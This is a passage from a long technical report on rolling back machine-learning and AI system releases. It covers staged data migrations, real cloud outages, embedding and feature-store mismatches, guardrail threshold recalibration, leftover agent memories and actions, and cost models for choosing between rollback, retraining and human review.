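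An outage three weeks earlier shows that an old arrangement can stop working while it's out of use. On 9 October, during a different Front Door fault, Microsoft rerouted traffic for its management websites to bypass the network. According to a copy of Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)*, engineers moved the traffic back about eight hours later, after confirming that the network had recovered. The websites began to fail again within four minutes, and the engineers later confirmed that moving the traffic back was the cause.

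A rollback ended another Azure outage, on 1 October 2026. A change had slowed the service that supplies settings to network gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Azure, and a surge of requests then overloaded the service. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, engineers paused updates and shifted traffic for hours with only temporary relief. They then reversed the change in one region, checked the result and continued with the others. Service was back to normal an hour after the rollback began. The change seems to have affected only the service's speed, not the format of stored data, so the older code could still read that data.

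A rollback can empty caches. A routine deployment in Azure's Sweden Central region cleared the caches of one internal service. With the caches empty, traffic to the service behind it rose to about 20 times the normal level, and requests to Azure's OpenAI models in the region failed intermittently for nearly six hours. A rollback is also a deployment, so reversing a release at the busiest hour could cause the same surge.

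### Changing the stored form in stages

To keep rollback possible, an operator can split a change to stored data into several releases. AWS describes the method for a service that is switching its stored files from one text format, XML, to another, JSON. In the Prepare release, the operator updates every server to read both formats but still write XML. In the Activate release, the servers start writing JSON. The operator then converts the old files to JSON, which AWS calls backfilling, before removing the code that reads XML.

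| Stage | Code reads | Code writes | Stored files | Earliest code that is safe to restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | XML | the original |
| Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | a mixture | Prepare |
| Backfill | XML and JSON | JSON | JSON, once finished | Prepare |
| Remove | JSON | JSON | JSON | Prepare, going through Activate |

The operator can undo either Prepare or Activate alone, but can't undo both and return to the original code, because that code can't read the JSON files. Similarly, going back from the final stage takes two steps, because every server has to be able to read XML again before any server starts writing it.

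The method fails if even one server misses the Prepare release, because that server can't read what the others write after Activate. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are running the new version. Sandeep Pokkunuri, the engineer who wrote AWS's guidance, therefore checked every server individually when he coordinated such a change for one of Amazon's databases. The same check at Knight would have found the eighth server.

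For the hospital's column, Prepare means adding an empty "creatinine" column next to "creat". The code still writes to "creat", but it reads from "creatinine" if that column has a value and from "creat" otherwise. This can return outdated values after a rollback. Suppose the Activate release stores a patient's value of 1.0 in "creatinine" on Monday. On Tuesday the engineer goes back to Prepare, and the code stores a value of 4.0 in "creat". The code will keep returning Monday's 1.0 because "creatinine" still has a value. The Prepare release should therefore empty "creatinine" whenever it writes to "creat".

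The hospital could also have the Activate release write to both columns for a few weeks. Version 6's original code would then still find every value, as long as every other program that records creatinine did the same. After a rollback to version 6, someone would have to copy the newer values across before version 7 returned.

AWS also stores a version number with each piece of data and counts how often its programs read and write each version. At the hospital, counting the records in the new form would show how many patients a rollback to the original code would affect. Once the number of records in the old form stays at zero, the engineer can remove the code that reads them.

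### Rehearsals and the point of no return

Amazon's engineers rehearse a rollback before the release. They install the new version on about half of the test servers, then on all of them, and then roll back the same way, while simulated users keep creating and reading records. Each stage lasts long enough for every scheduled job to run at least once. If the hospital tested only whether version 6 starts, it would miss the patient with the creatinine of 4.0. A rehearsal in which version 7 saves patient records and version 6 then scores those patients would reveal the problem.

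AWS gives two examples of tests that missed a fault because old and new code never ran at the same time. In one, the test system had a single server for each service. In the other, it had several servers, but engineers upgraded them all at once to save time.

No test system reproduces everything. Applied Computing Research Labs, which makes a tool for simulating upgrades of Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over many servers, says in its slides that replicating a production environment is "impossible" and names networking as the first thing missing. Microsoft therefore also breaks parts of its systems on purpose. In a drill in January 2026, engineers injected faulty customer settings into Azure Front Door. A process that now tests settings before the live servers load them crashed, as intended, and the update stopped within about five seconds without affecting any customer.

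Even a staged migration reaches a point after which it isn't safe to return to the original code. For the files, that point is the first write in JSON. AWS usually waits a few days between Prepare and Activate in case someone needs to return to the original code.

How long to wait depends on how quickly the operator would notice a fault. The CUSUM detector described earlier would need about a day to detect a rise in the hospital's error rate from 5% to 10%, but more than eight days to detect a rise to 6%. With a three-day wait, the hospital would probably detect the larger rise while it could still roll back, but not the smaller one. If a rise of one percentage point matters to the hospital, it should wait at least ten days or release the new model and the new data format separately.

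The engineer should record the point of no return where the person on call will see it. Better still, the deployment tool can block anyone from restoring the original code once any record exists in the new form, much as a phone blocks old versions of its software. Someone should be able to override the block deliberately, because losing a few records may be better than continuing to run a dangerous program.

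A rollback should also go through the same checks as any other change. In the Front Door fault of 9 October 2025, Microsoft's protection system had blocked the faulty settings, but engineers bypassed it while cleaning up by hand. The settings then spread and disrupted traffic, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft now sends such clean-ups through the usual stages and health checks.

### When to repair forward

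Repairing forward means keeping the new version, or the current server setup, and fixing the fault there. It is usually safer than rolling back if the old version can't read recent records, if going back would discard data that people need, or if the older copy may contain the same fault. It also makes sense for a small fault with a known cause. For example, if version 7 works except for one misspelt column name, correcting the name is less risky than reversing a migration.

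AWS advises an operator who has rolled back one installation to consider rolling back others that might have the same fault. If the fault seems specific to one installation, the operator can wait for a corrected release instead of rolling back the others. AWS adds that the operator should be able to compare the two versions in detail, including changes in outside software libraries.

The drawback of repairing forward is that the failure continues until the repair works, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)* describes how Reddit went down on 14 March 2023 after a failed Kubernetes upgrade. Its engineers had to choose between fixing the system on the spot and a lengthy restore. The cause was very hard to find, and the site was down for 314 minutes.

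Suppose the hospital's list is down and restoring the database takes five hours. Each repair attempt takes two hours and works half the time, so repairs take four hours on average, an hour less than the restore. But one time in eight, the first three attempts all fail. If the engineer starts the restore only then, the nurses are without a list for eleven hours.

Restoring and repairing at the same time avoids most of this risk. If one person starts the restore on separate servers while another tries to repair the fault, the list is back within five hours, and after three and a quarter hours on average. GitHub's engineers similarly began restoring from backups while other teams looked for faster methods. Before switching to the restored database, the hospital would still have to add the records written since the backup.

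The operator can also reduce the harm done while waiting. GitHub stopped all new releases and paused the jobs that would have written more data, because each new write makes the copies harder to reconcile. The hospital can withdraw a misleading list and have nurses check patients on a fixed schedule. This takes staff time, but it gives the engineer hours to find the fault without exposing patients to more wrong scores.

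The hospital can often restore the older model without restoring the older code for reading the database. It keeps version 7's database code and the new column, and adds a small program that converts each record into the format version 6 was trained on, including the old units. This leaves all the stored data in place. (Other things that AI systems store, such as embeddings, feature stores and agents' memories, may be harder to convert.) Because the conversion code is new, the engineer should run the combined system on past patients' records before the nurses see its lists, and check that version 6 gives the same scores as it did at the time.

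## Data, memories and actions that outlast an AI model

A small conversion program is enough for creatinine because the engineer knows the exact rule for turning new units into old ones. Much of what builds up around an AI model has no such rule. Suppose the hospital also runs an assistant, built on a language model, that searches old ward notes, keeps its own notes on each ward's routines, messages staff and orders supplies. If the hospital restores the previous version after two weeks, the newer version's search index, cached answers, open conversations and notes remain, as do the supplies it ordered.

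### Embeddings from two models

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, such as a ward note, a picture or a customer. To search the notes, the assistant's embedding model turns the question into an embedding too. For each note, the program then multiplies each number in the question's embedding by the matching number in the note's embedding and adds up the products. It returns the notes with the highest totals.

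The numbers one model uses to represent text can't be meaningfully compared with another model's. Suppose one model represents notes about kidneys as (1, 0) and notes about hearts as (0, 1), and another model does the reverse. Each model works with its own index. But if the first model encodes a question about kidneys and the search uses the second model's index, the question scores 0 against the kidney notes and 1 against the heart notes. The search then returns the heart notes without any error message. If the two models produce lists of different lengths, the search fails with an error, which is easy to notice.

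In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) measured how many search results are lost when an operator upgrades the model but keeps the old index. On three collections of text, searches with the new model returned 59% to 72% of the results they would have returned from an index built with that model. When the old index came from a much simpler kind of model, they returned 21%. The higher figures are surprising because one model in those tests produces lists of 384 numbers and the other produces lists of 768, which a program can't compare without some conversion. A rollback creates the opposite mismatch, where the old model searches an index built with the new one, and there is no obvious reason to expect a smaller loss.

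Vejendla's remedy is an adapter, a small program that learns to translate one model's embeddings into the other's. It recovered 95% to 99% of the new model's results. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, object that an adapter should also beat the old model with its old index, since otherwise the operator would do better not to upgrade. They tested five kinds of adapter on 15 pairs of models, and on 14 pairs even the best adapter did worse than the old model. In one typical pair, the old model found 83% of the passages people had judged relevant, the new one 88% and the best adapter 56%. An adapter therefore also looks like a poor emergency measure for a rollback.

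Keeping the old index is safer. In the usual upgrade that Zhao and colleagues describe, the operator builds a second index with the new model, checks it, switches searches over and then retires the first. Until that last step, the operator can switch back. This takes twice the storage, and every new document has to go into both indexes. Suppose the hospital has a million notes, adds 2,000 a day and stops updating the old index on the day of the switch. Two weeks later, that index lacks 28,000 notes. Encoding them with the old model takes about 3% of the work of a full rebuild. The engineer must also repeat any deletions, or notes that the hospital has removed will reappear in searches.

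### Inputs newer than the model

A feature store is a database of precomputed inputs that a model can fetch quickly. Dzhoha and Malykh (2026), in *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization*, describe how one complicates rollback at Zalando, an online fashion shop. Zalando's ranking model orders products for each customer partly by an embedding of that customer's long-term taste. These embeddings can take up terabytes, so the store keeps only the latest version. If engineers restore a ranking model from ten days ago, it receives today's embeddings, and they often can't return the whole table to an earlier version during an incident.

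Zalando therefore limits how far the embeddings can move. Each product has a fixed embedding based on its pictures and description. A customer's embedding is the plain average over the products that the customer clicked on, saved or bought between 365 and 60 days ago. It can change only when products enter or leave this 305-day window. If the window contains N products, the turnover over a rollback of some number of days is

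τ = (products that entered + products that left) / N

and the distance between the embedding the old model expects and the one it receives is at most

τ × (length of the longest product embedding)

because each product that enters or leaves shifts the average by at most its own length divided by N. If every product embedding has length 1, the limit is simply τ. For a customer who shops at a steady rate, ten days bring in 10/305 of the products and remove another 10/305, so τ is 20/305, or about 0.066. (A window covering all 365 days would give 20/365, or 0.055.)

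The measured turnover was close to this, at 0.7% after one day, 2.8% after five and 5.4% after ten. The average cosine between old and new embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way, was still 0.985 after ten days. That is slightly lower than the turnover would suggest for embeddings of length 1, which would keep a cosine of at least 0.998 after moving by 0.054. Either some customers' embeddings moved much further than the average turnover suggests, or many are much shorter than 1, which happens when a customer's products are unlike each other.

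Dzhoha and Malykh also tested rankings offline with mismatched embeddings. As the model aged, its rankings got worse more slowly than those of a model without the taste embeddings, by 1.65% at ten days. This suggests that the mismatch did little harm on average. The test doesn't show how much the fixed product embeddings helped, because it didn't include a comparison with taste embeddings that could move freely.

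The bound is weak for customers who rarely shop. If a customer has five products in the window, and one leaves while another enters, τ is 0.4. The formula also assumes that N stays the same. If a tenth product joins nine others and none leaves, τ is 0.1, but the average can move by up to 0.2. If Zalando replaced the model behind the product embeddings, every customer's embedding would change even with no turnover. The bound also wouldn't apply to a newer design in the paper, which produces customer embeddings with a trained network instead of by averaging.

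An older model may also need inputs that no longer exist. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta removes inputs from its ad-ranking models. Meta usually lowers the share of requests that include an input by 1 or 2 percentage points a day, and the models adjust because they retrain continually. This prevented 50% to 55% of the loss caused by removing an input all at once. A rollback brings back part of that sudden loss because the older model learned from data that included the input more often. If the share falls by 2 percentage points a day, it was 50 points higher 25 days ago. Meta can reverse a removal while it is under way, but once engineers have deleted the code that computes the input, they would have to rebuild it first.

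### Thresholds on a different scale

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with another public version without changing the classifier or threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 such tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts across all thresholds, never changed by more than 0.0058.

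A restored model likewise needs its own threshold, which the operator can store with the model version. The operator can also run the restored model on a stored set of harmless prompts and pick the threshold that 1% of them reach. In nine of the tests, this returned the rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels.

If many programs use the same score, resetting each threshold takes time. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, instead converts every release's scores to one fixed scale. On this scale, a threshold of 0.3 always flags 1% of harmless cases and a threshold of 0.5 flags 0.1%, so other programs can keep their settings whichever version is running. To get a false-positive rate p right to within a fraction r of its value takes about

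4 / (r² × p)

harmless cases. For a rate of 1%, give or take a quarter, that is 6,400 cases, and for 0.1% it is 64,000. Berlin tested the scale on one fraud detector, not on a series of releases, so how well it holds up after a rollback is still an open question.

### Conversations, notes and prompts

A restored language model often has to continue conversations that the newer one began. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that the restored model can't reuse the newer model's KV cache, which stores the results of its internal computation on the text so far. The restored model has to process the text again, which takes time but does no lasting damage.

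The text itself can have a larger effect. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every reply in a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. They compared the results with conversations that the second model had written alone. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, the switch changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points. A quarter of the 72 pairings showed a statistically significant change, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance.

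One of these pairings resembles a rollback. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate was 8.6 points higher when it continued from the newer Gemini 3 Flash's replies than from its own. It also improved when it continued from most of the other models' replies, so the gain may be specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than typical of rollbacks. Other models can do worse even when the earlier replies come from a stronger model. On a test of questions about a passage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-v3.2, yet DeepSeek scored 2.5 points lower out of 100 when it continued from Claude's replies instead of its own. The effect depends on the pair of models, so Khraishi and colleagues advise replaying old conversations through a model before switching to it.

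After a rollback, the history probably still contains some bad replies from the drifted model. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested agents on shopping, travel planning and web searches, in which each task depends on earlier ones. When a large model took over from a small one and received the full history, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks on average. With summaries of the history it completed 29.9%, still less than when it had done the earlier tasks itself. In the shopping tasks, the large model mentioned the budget and verification almost as rarely as the small one had. It generally did worse with the small model's history than with its own, even when both contained the same successes and failures, so the earlier mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

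When the small model took over from the large one, however, summaries reduced the small model's success from 28.6% to 14.7%. The operator should therefore summarise only what the worse version wrote, which requires a log of which version wrote each reply. Neither study tested harms such as flattery. But when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, people's open conversations presumably still contained the flattering replies, and the older version may have continued in the same tone.

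The assistant's own notes can do harm for longer. Suppose the faulty version misread a message and wrote "Ward 4 has approved automatic reordering". The restored version will find the note months later and place orders, with nothing to show that Ward 4 never gave its approval. If every note has a date, a version and a link to its source, the engineer can hide all notes from those two weeks until someone has checked them.

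Cached answers are easier to deal with. If the assistant reuses its replies to common questions for up to a week, staff may keep getting the faulty version's replies for up to a week after the rollback. The engineer can clear the cached replies, preferably in batches so that the questions don't all reach the model at once.

Prompts and tools cause trouble after a rollback because engineers adapted them to the newer version. They may have deleted an instruction that only the older model needs, or changed an ordering tool so that it requires a delivery date, which the older model never supplies.

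### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Sometimes only the stored data needs reverting. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file that lists the traits, or features, it uses, and a program rebuilds this file every five minutes. A change to database permissions made the query behind the file return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). This increased the number of features listed from about 60 to more than the 200 that the traffic software could handle.

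The newer version of that software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. The older version, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. An earlier model would presumably have failed too, because it would have read the same file. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the model had suddenly gone bad. Falling back to older traffic software for two services reduced the damage but left the fault in place.

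At first only some of the database servers had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. About three hours after the first errors, they stopped the program that made the files, confirmed that an earlier file worked and sent it to every server. If they had left the program running, it could have replaced the good file within minutes.

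Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, but some services needed restarts until 17:06. In the meantime, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard. Some automatic email moves had also failed during the outage, and staff had to review and repair them separately.

### A rollback experiment with a simulated robot

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested rollback on a simulated robot arm with replaceable software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. After activating a newer module, they disturbed the simulation with sensor noise, slow motors, a shift in the objects or all of these together. If performance got bad enough, a monitor restored the previous module. Across five runs of 48 attempts each, the rollback returned the arm to a safe working state 79.6% of the time and failed in about 49 of the 240 attempts.

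After a rollback, the arm's success at its tasks recovered only partially. This is to be expected, because the disturbances were in the simulated world and affected the older module too. Success rates for the four kinds of disturbance were between 78% and 82%, and they varied so much from run to run that no kind was clearly harder than another.

A newer version can also remove something that the rollback needs. Qin and colleagues describe a grasping module that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. The robot succeeds more often, but its rollback procedure had relied on that check. They estimate that without a test for such changes before release, rollbacks would have worked only 58.3% of the time. They recalculated this figure from recorded runs rather than running a new experiment.

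The researchers planted the faults themselves, and their simulator can restore the arm's state instantly. A real arm may be holding a glass when the rollback begins and would have to put it down safely first. The 79.6% figure is therefore probably optimistic for real robots. It is even weaker evidence about a software agent that has been sending messages and spending money.

### What no rollback reaches

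In the shopping tasks of Choi and colleagues, the new model continues with whatever the previous one bought. If the first model spent $70 of a $100 budget on the wrong item, the second has $30 left, however good it is. Restoring an older version of the hospital's assistant leaves every order in place, just as removing Knight Capital's code left its trades in place.

The hospital can only take further actions to repair the damage, and these have drawbacks. A supplier may refund an order but charge for the return. Some staff will have acted on the wrong message before the correction reaches them. If a coding agent has merged faulty code, programmers can remove it, but others may have built on it since, and customers may already have installed a program that contains it. If the code exposed a password, someone also has to change the password.

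The engineer should first stop any actions that are still waiting, because a rollback doesn't cancel an order that the faulty version scheduled for tomorrow. The engineer then needs a list of everything that version did. Suppose it placed 400 orders and 10% were wrong. Cancelling all 400 would also cancel 360 good orders, so staff should review them, starting with the ones that could do the most harm. Without a version number on each order, staff would have to search through everything the assistant ever bought.

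Training data can bring the fault back later. In Meta's system, the values that a model receives in service also go into its next round of training data. This keeps training and service consistent, but a fault in those values can also get into the next model. Suppose the hospital's laboratory reported creatinine in the wrong units for one week, making the values 88 times too high. If the hospital retrains on the last 30 days, that week makes up 23% of the data. If it retrains on five years, the week makes up only 0.4% but still raises the average creatinine by about a third, which distorts any preprocessing that scales values by their average.

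The hospital should therefore pause scheduled retraining when it rolls back, or version 8 may reproduce the fault. In this case it can convert the values and keep the records. Other damage is harder to repair. If nurses followed a misleading list that week, some patients' outcomes changed, and no conversion can recover what would have happened otherwise. User feedback is also hard to repair, because training the next model on thumbs-up ratings for a flattering one would reward flattery again.

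### An inventory before release

The hospital can work out most of this before it releases a new version. Each item needs one named person who can act on it during an incident:

| Item | Owner | What to keep | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search index | Search engineer | The old index, with new notes still going in | Switch the index and the embedding model together |
| Feature store | Data engineer | Old definitions and the code for removed inputs | Serve the inputs the old model expects |
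| Cached answers | Operations engineer | The model version behind each answer | Clear the faulty version's answers in batches |
| Conversations | Assistant's product manager | The version that wrote each reply | Summarise the faulty replies or start afresh |
| Assistant's notes | Assistant's product manager | Date, version and source of each note | Hide the notes until someone has checked them |
| Thresholds | Model engineer | The value for each version and a set of harmless cases | Restore the value and measure the false-positive rate |
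| Prompts and tools | Assistant's developer | A copy with each model version | Restore them as a set |
| Orders and messages | Head of purchasing and ward managers | A log with version, recipient and amount | Cancel what is waiting, then review and correct the rest |
| Training data | Model engineer | The version in service and the source of each record | Pause retraining, then repair or exclude records |

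The number of records a data fault affects is a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. In a simulated example by Leest and colleagues, a model that predicts which customers will leave was given data with several faults. A failed link to customer profiles affected a substantial share of the records, but repairing it would have improved the predictions only a little. Correcting a changed code for payment methods would have improved them most.

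The last column will stay empty for some items, because the hospital can't undo some actions, such as sending a message. In those cases it can limit what a new version does in its first weeks. It might have a nurse approve messages about treatment, or hold large orders for a day before they go to the supplier, so that they are still easy to cancel if the engineer finds a fault that day.

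## Choosing between rollback, recalibration, retraining and human review

An engineer who knows what a rollback would and wouldn't undo can compare it with the other responses. But the cause is usually still uncertain at that point, and a rollback helps if version 7 is at fault but can do harm otherwise.

### When a rollback is worth it

Let p be the chance that the new version is at fault. Let G be the harm a rollback would prevent if so, H the harm it would do if not, and C the cost of switching. A rollback is worth it when

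p × G > (1 − p) × H + C

H is usually above zero because the older version lacks later fixes and often fits today's patients less well. C includes staff time and the risk that the switch goes wrong.

Suppose the hospital measures harm over the coming week in dangerously late transfers to intensive care. Rolling back prevents 5 of them if version 7 is at fault and causes 2 if it isn't. The switch itself counts as another 0.2 in either case. In the earlier example, an alarm alone meant about a 15% chance of a real fault. At that probability, the expected benefit of rolling back is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 and the expected harm is 0.85 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.9, so the engineer should leave version 7 running. If a replay of both versions then raises the probability to 80%, the expected benefit is 4 and the expected harm is 0.6, so the engineer should roll back.

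Even 15% is probably too high for p, because that figure is the chance that anything is wrong, including a broken data feed that would also cause errors in version 6.

Solving the inequality for p gives a threshold:

p > (H + C) / (G + H)

Here that is 2.2/7, or 31%. The engineer therefore doesn't need a precise estimate, since 40% and 90% lead to the same decision.

To raise the probability that version 7 is at fault from 15% to 80%, a replay result has to be about 23 times as likely if version 7 is at fault as if it isn't. A replay would provide this evidence if it favoured version 6 in 90% of cases where version 7 was at fault and in 4% of cases where it wasn't. Compared with leaving version 7 alone, running such a replay first and following its result would prevent 0.57 late transfers on average, minus any harm a fault does in the meantime. Rolling back on the alarm alone would add 1.15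 late transfers on average.

If the replay covers enough patients, the engineer can drop p and compare the harm each version would do. A rollback is worth it if the current version would do more harm than the earlier one by more than C.

### When the harm can't be undone

The threshold depends heavily on how bad the possible harms are. With C still at 0.2:

| Situation | G | H | Roll back if p exceeds |
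| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fault | 5 | 2 | 31% |
| The new version may be doing severe harm | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Either version may do severe harm | 50 | 50 | 50% |

An alarm with p = 0.15 is enough to justify a rollback in the second situation but not in the third, for example because version 6 fails on dialysis patients. In the third situation, though, patients could die if version 7 keeps running while someone investigates.

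The hospital can then withdraw the list and have nurses check patients themselves. Suppose a replay takes a day and the burden of the extra checks is equivalent to 0.5 late transfers. A fault that does 50 units of harm a week does about 7 a day, so at p = 0.15 leaving the model on for that day does 1.07 units of harm on average. That is more than the 0.5 from the extra checks, so the hospital should pause the model. For an ordinary fault, leaving it on does only 0.11 units of harm on average, so the hospital should keep the list while it runs the replay.

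Pausing works whether the fault is in the model, the data or the world, and the hospital can reverse it within minutes. But if the model normally finds patients whom nurses would miss, a day without it could also lead to deaths. And the nurses need time for the extra checks, which they may not have in the middle of flu season.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) has a similar rule for AI agents that stray from their task. Rollback here means returning the agent to an earlier step, not replacing its model. A language model reviews the agent's steps and lists its writes (changes to files, databases or other systems). If an off-task write is irreversible or unrelated to the task, a person takes over. Otherwise, the agent returns to the step just before it first strayed. The rule depends on an accurate review. If the review misses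 a payment, the agent restarts as if it had never paid and may pay twice.

### When retraining pays for itself

An engineer can replay an old version, but not one that doesn't exist yet. Deciding whether to retrain therefore means forecasting how good the new model will be. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over several periods as

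total cost = e × N × [α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)]

where e is the cost of one error, N is the number of predictions per period, and α = c/(e × N), with c the cost of one retraining. Retraining now is worth it if the fall in the error rate, added up over the periods until the next retraining, exceeds α.

Suppose the hospital makes 6,000 predictions a month and one retraining costs as much as 120 errors. Then α is 120/6,000 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A new model that lowers the error rate by half a point is worth training if the hospital uses it for six months, because it saves 3 points in total. If the hospital replaces it after three months, it saves only 1.5 points and isn't worth training.

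Regol and colleagues forecast accuracy with a small statistical model. They fit it to the operator's past versions, typically 10 to 20, and how each performed on later data. The model uses the training date, the date of use, the time between them and how far the average input data has moved. It gives a range of likely accuracies for each possible version. The decision then uses the 95% quantile of the predicted costs to guard against noisy forecasts.

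On five real and two synthetic datasets, the forecasting method had lower combined costs than the alternatives. Retraining after every drift alarm worked well when retraining was cheap, but led to far too much retraining when it was expensive. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), a looser significance level for the alarm helps when retraining is cheap and a stricter one helps when it is expensive. This means an operator would have to retune the detector whenever costs changed. Misjudging α made little difference to the forecasting method, which is reassuring because few operators know what retraining costs them. In one of the paper's examples, a search of 188 image models for the best one to build on, training took two days on four high-end processors.

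In the formula, the newest model is always the one in service, so going back to an older version is never an option, even if the newest model is worse.

### Testing a policy with all three responses

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that can retrain, alert a person or roll back. They expected it never to do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, and to do much better when labels are scarce, retraining is expensive or inputs are corrupt.

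Their policy, RAR (for Retrain-Alert-Rollback), retrains only if three gates pass:

1. A detector has signalled a change in the model's errors.
2. Outcomes are known for at least 70% of the cases in the training window, which starts at the estimated time of the change.
3. The model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. The period used for comparison ends 200 cases before the estimated change, since detectors react late and the last few cases may already have drifted.

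If the detector has signalled a change but gate 2 or 3 fails, RAR keeps the current model and alerts a person. It also sends an alert if the detector has not signalled a change but accuracy slips or the inputs look doubtful.

Every retrained model then goes through a two-stage canary. It first handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have known outcomes. If it does well enough, it handles all cases until 600 more outcomes are known, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. RAR looks at the cases where exactly one of the two models is right, and keeps the new model only if it is right in enough of them. The bar is low, and a new model that is no better than the old one would clear it about 16% of the time.

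RAR rolls back during either stage for any of three causes:

- The new model is at least 3 points less accurate than the old one.
- The inputs have been corrupt for some time, for example because a value is stuck or far outside its usual range.
- The new model does worse than always predicting the most common outcome.

RAR then enters a hold period, during which it can't retrain. After a model failure, the hold lasts 1,500 cases, but it can end early if accuracy collapses while inputs are clean and outcomes are available. After corruption, the hold lasts up to 5,000 cases and ends early only if the inputs have been clean for 200 cases in a row.

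These rollbacks all happen during the trial. RAR never returns to the previous model once it has accepted a new one, so the study provides little evidence about rolling back a version that has been in service for weeks.

The experiment used 13 streams of data in which outcomes became known 800 cases late. Eight were real, covering electricity prices, forest types, flight delays, weather, poker hands and three sets of insect sensor readings. The researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real streams. They compared RAR with six other policies:

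- never responding
- retraining every 2,700 cases
- retraining at every drift alarm and releasing the result at once
- retraining at every alarm, with the canary
- sending alerts only
- retraining at an alarm if the expected gain exceeds the cost

A policy's net utility was its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each action it took. The penalty for retraining was ρ, equivalent to ρ extra errors. It was ρ/5 for a rollback and ρ/20 for an alert.

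### Why the canary lowered the score

The results did not support the hypothesis. With ρ = 1, retraining on a schedule or at every alarm had the best score on every stream, counting a tie on poker hands. RAR was in the middle, and its average rank did not differ significantly from that of any other policy.

The formula from Regol and colleagues explains much of this. With ρ = 1 and a retraining every 2,700 cases, α is 1/2,700, so retraining is worthwhile if the new model improves accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. That threshold is so low that delaying or rejecting new models is bound to give worse results unless many of them are bad.

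Adding the canary to alarm-triggered retraining lowered the score on 11 of the 13 streams and raised it on one. On the forest data, the addition led to 57 rollbacks per run and 18,595 fewer correct predictions, or 3.2% of all cases. Removing the canary from RAR, which also removes its rollbacks, raised the score on 11 streams.

A test on 600 cases is too small to detect a small improvement reliably. Suppose a new model is 1 point more accurate than the old one, and in 10% of cases one model is right and the other is wrong. The new model then has only about a 40% chance of passing the final check. If it is rejected, the next 10,000 cases will have 100 fewer correct predictions than they could have had, while the retraining itself was counted as equivalent to losing one.

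The canary is also slow. Waiting for outcomes, retraining and passing both stages takes about 6,390 cases with the study's settings. At the hospital, where outcomes arrive after a day and there are 200 new patients a day, the whole process would take about 23 days, more than half of them in the canary. RAR did relatively well on an insect stream whose changes were at least 25,497 cases apart, but on a weather stream that changed every 2,253 cases, it did worse than never responding in 25 of 30 runs.

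Sadeghian and colleagues meant to show the value of rollback on a stream of flight records, some of which were subtly corrupted with wrong units or missing values. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back after the corruption began because of model quality. But it finished 25,819 points behind retraining at every alarm and 23,361 behind retraining on a schedule.

The corruption can't be the main reason for that loss, because RAR was also 28,735 points behind the policy of retraining at every alarm on the same flight data without added corruption. The researchers blame gate 2, which leaves RAR with about 30% less training data, and a learning algorithm that needs a lot of data because it splits the records by thousands of flight numbers. The added corruption also lasted to the end of the stream, so the old model never got back the clean inputs it had learned from, and a model trained on the corrupted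 ones may have suited the rest of the stream better. We can therefore learn little from this test about faults that engineers repair within a week.

### When caution pays

As retraining gets more expensive, RAR's caution begins to help. On four streams, there was a clear range of costs in which it beat retraining on a schedule, retraining at every alarm and never responding:

| Stream | RAR beats all three if one retraining costs |
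| --- | --- |
| Electricity, with corruption and then drift | 41 to 1,013 errors |
| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 errors |
| Forest types, with gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 errors |
| Electricity, with abrupt drift | 237 to 961 errors |

Below these ranges, frequent retraining is better. Above them, even RAR retrains too often, and doing nothing is better. This comparison didn't include the policy that weighs expected gain against cost. In a separate comparison, that policy beat RAR on 10 of 13 streams when each retraining counted as 1 error, while RAR led on five streams when each counted as 100.

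Whether a real operator falls within such a range depends on how serious an error is compared with a retraining. If retraining takes the hospital's engineer two working days and a false alarm takes a nurse five minutes, one retraining uses as much staff time as 192 false alarms, which puts ρ inside three of the four ranges. But if the error is a missed patient, it may well be worse than two days of an engineer's work, which would put ρ below 1.

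The score counts every wrong prediction equally, so it can't represent this difference. A canary exists partly to stop the rare model that does severe harm. Removing it from RAR gained 14,242 correct predictions on the forest data, but a hospital might accept that many extra false alarms to prevent a few deaths. The study doesn't show that the canary would prevent such deaths. Adding it to alarm-triggered retraining reduced the worst temporary fall in accuracy on only 6 of 13 streams.

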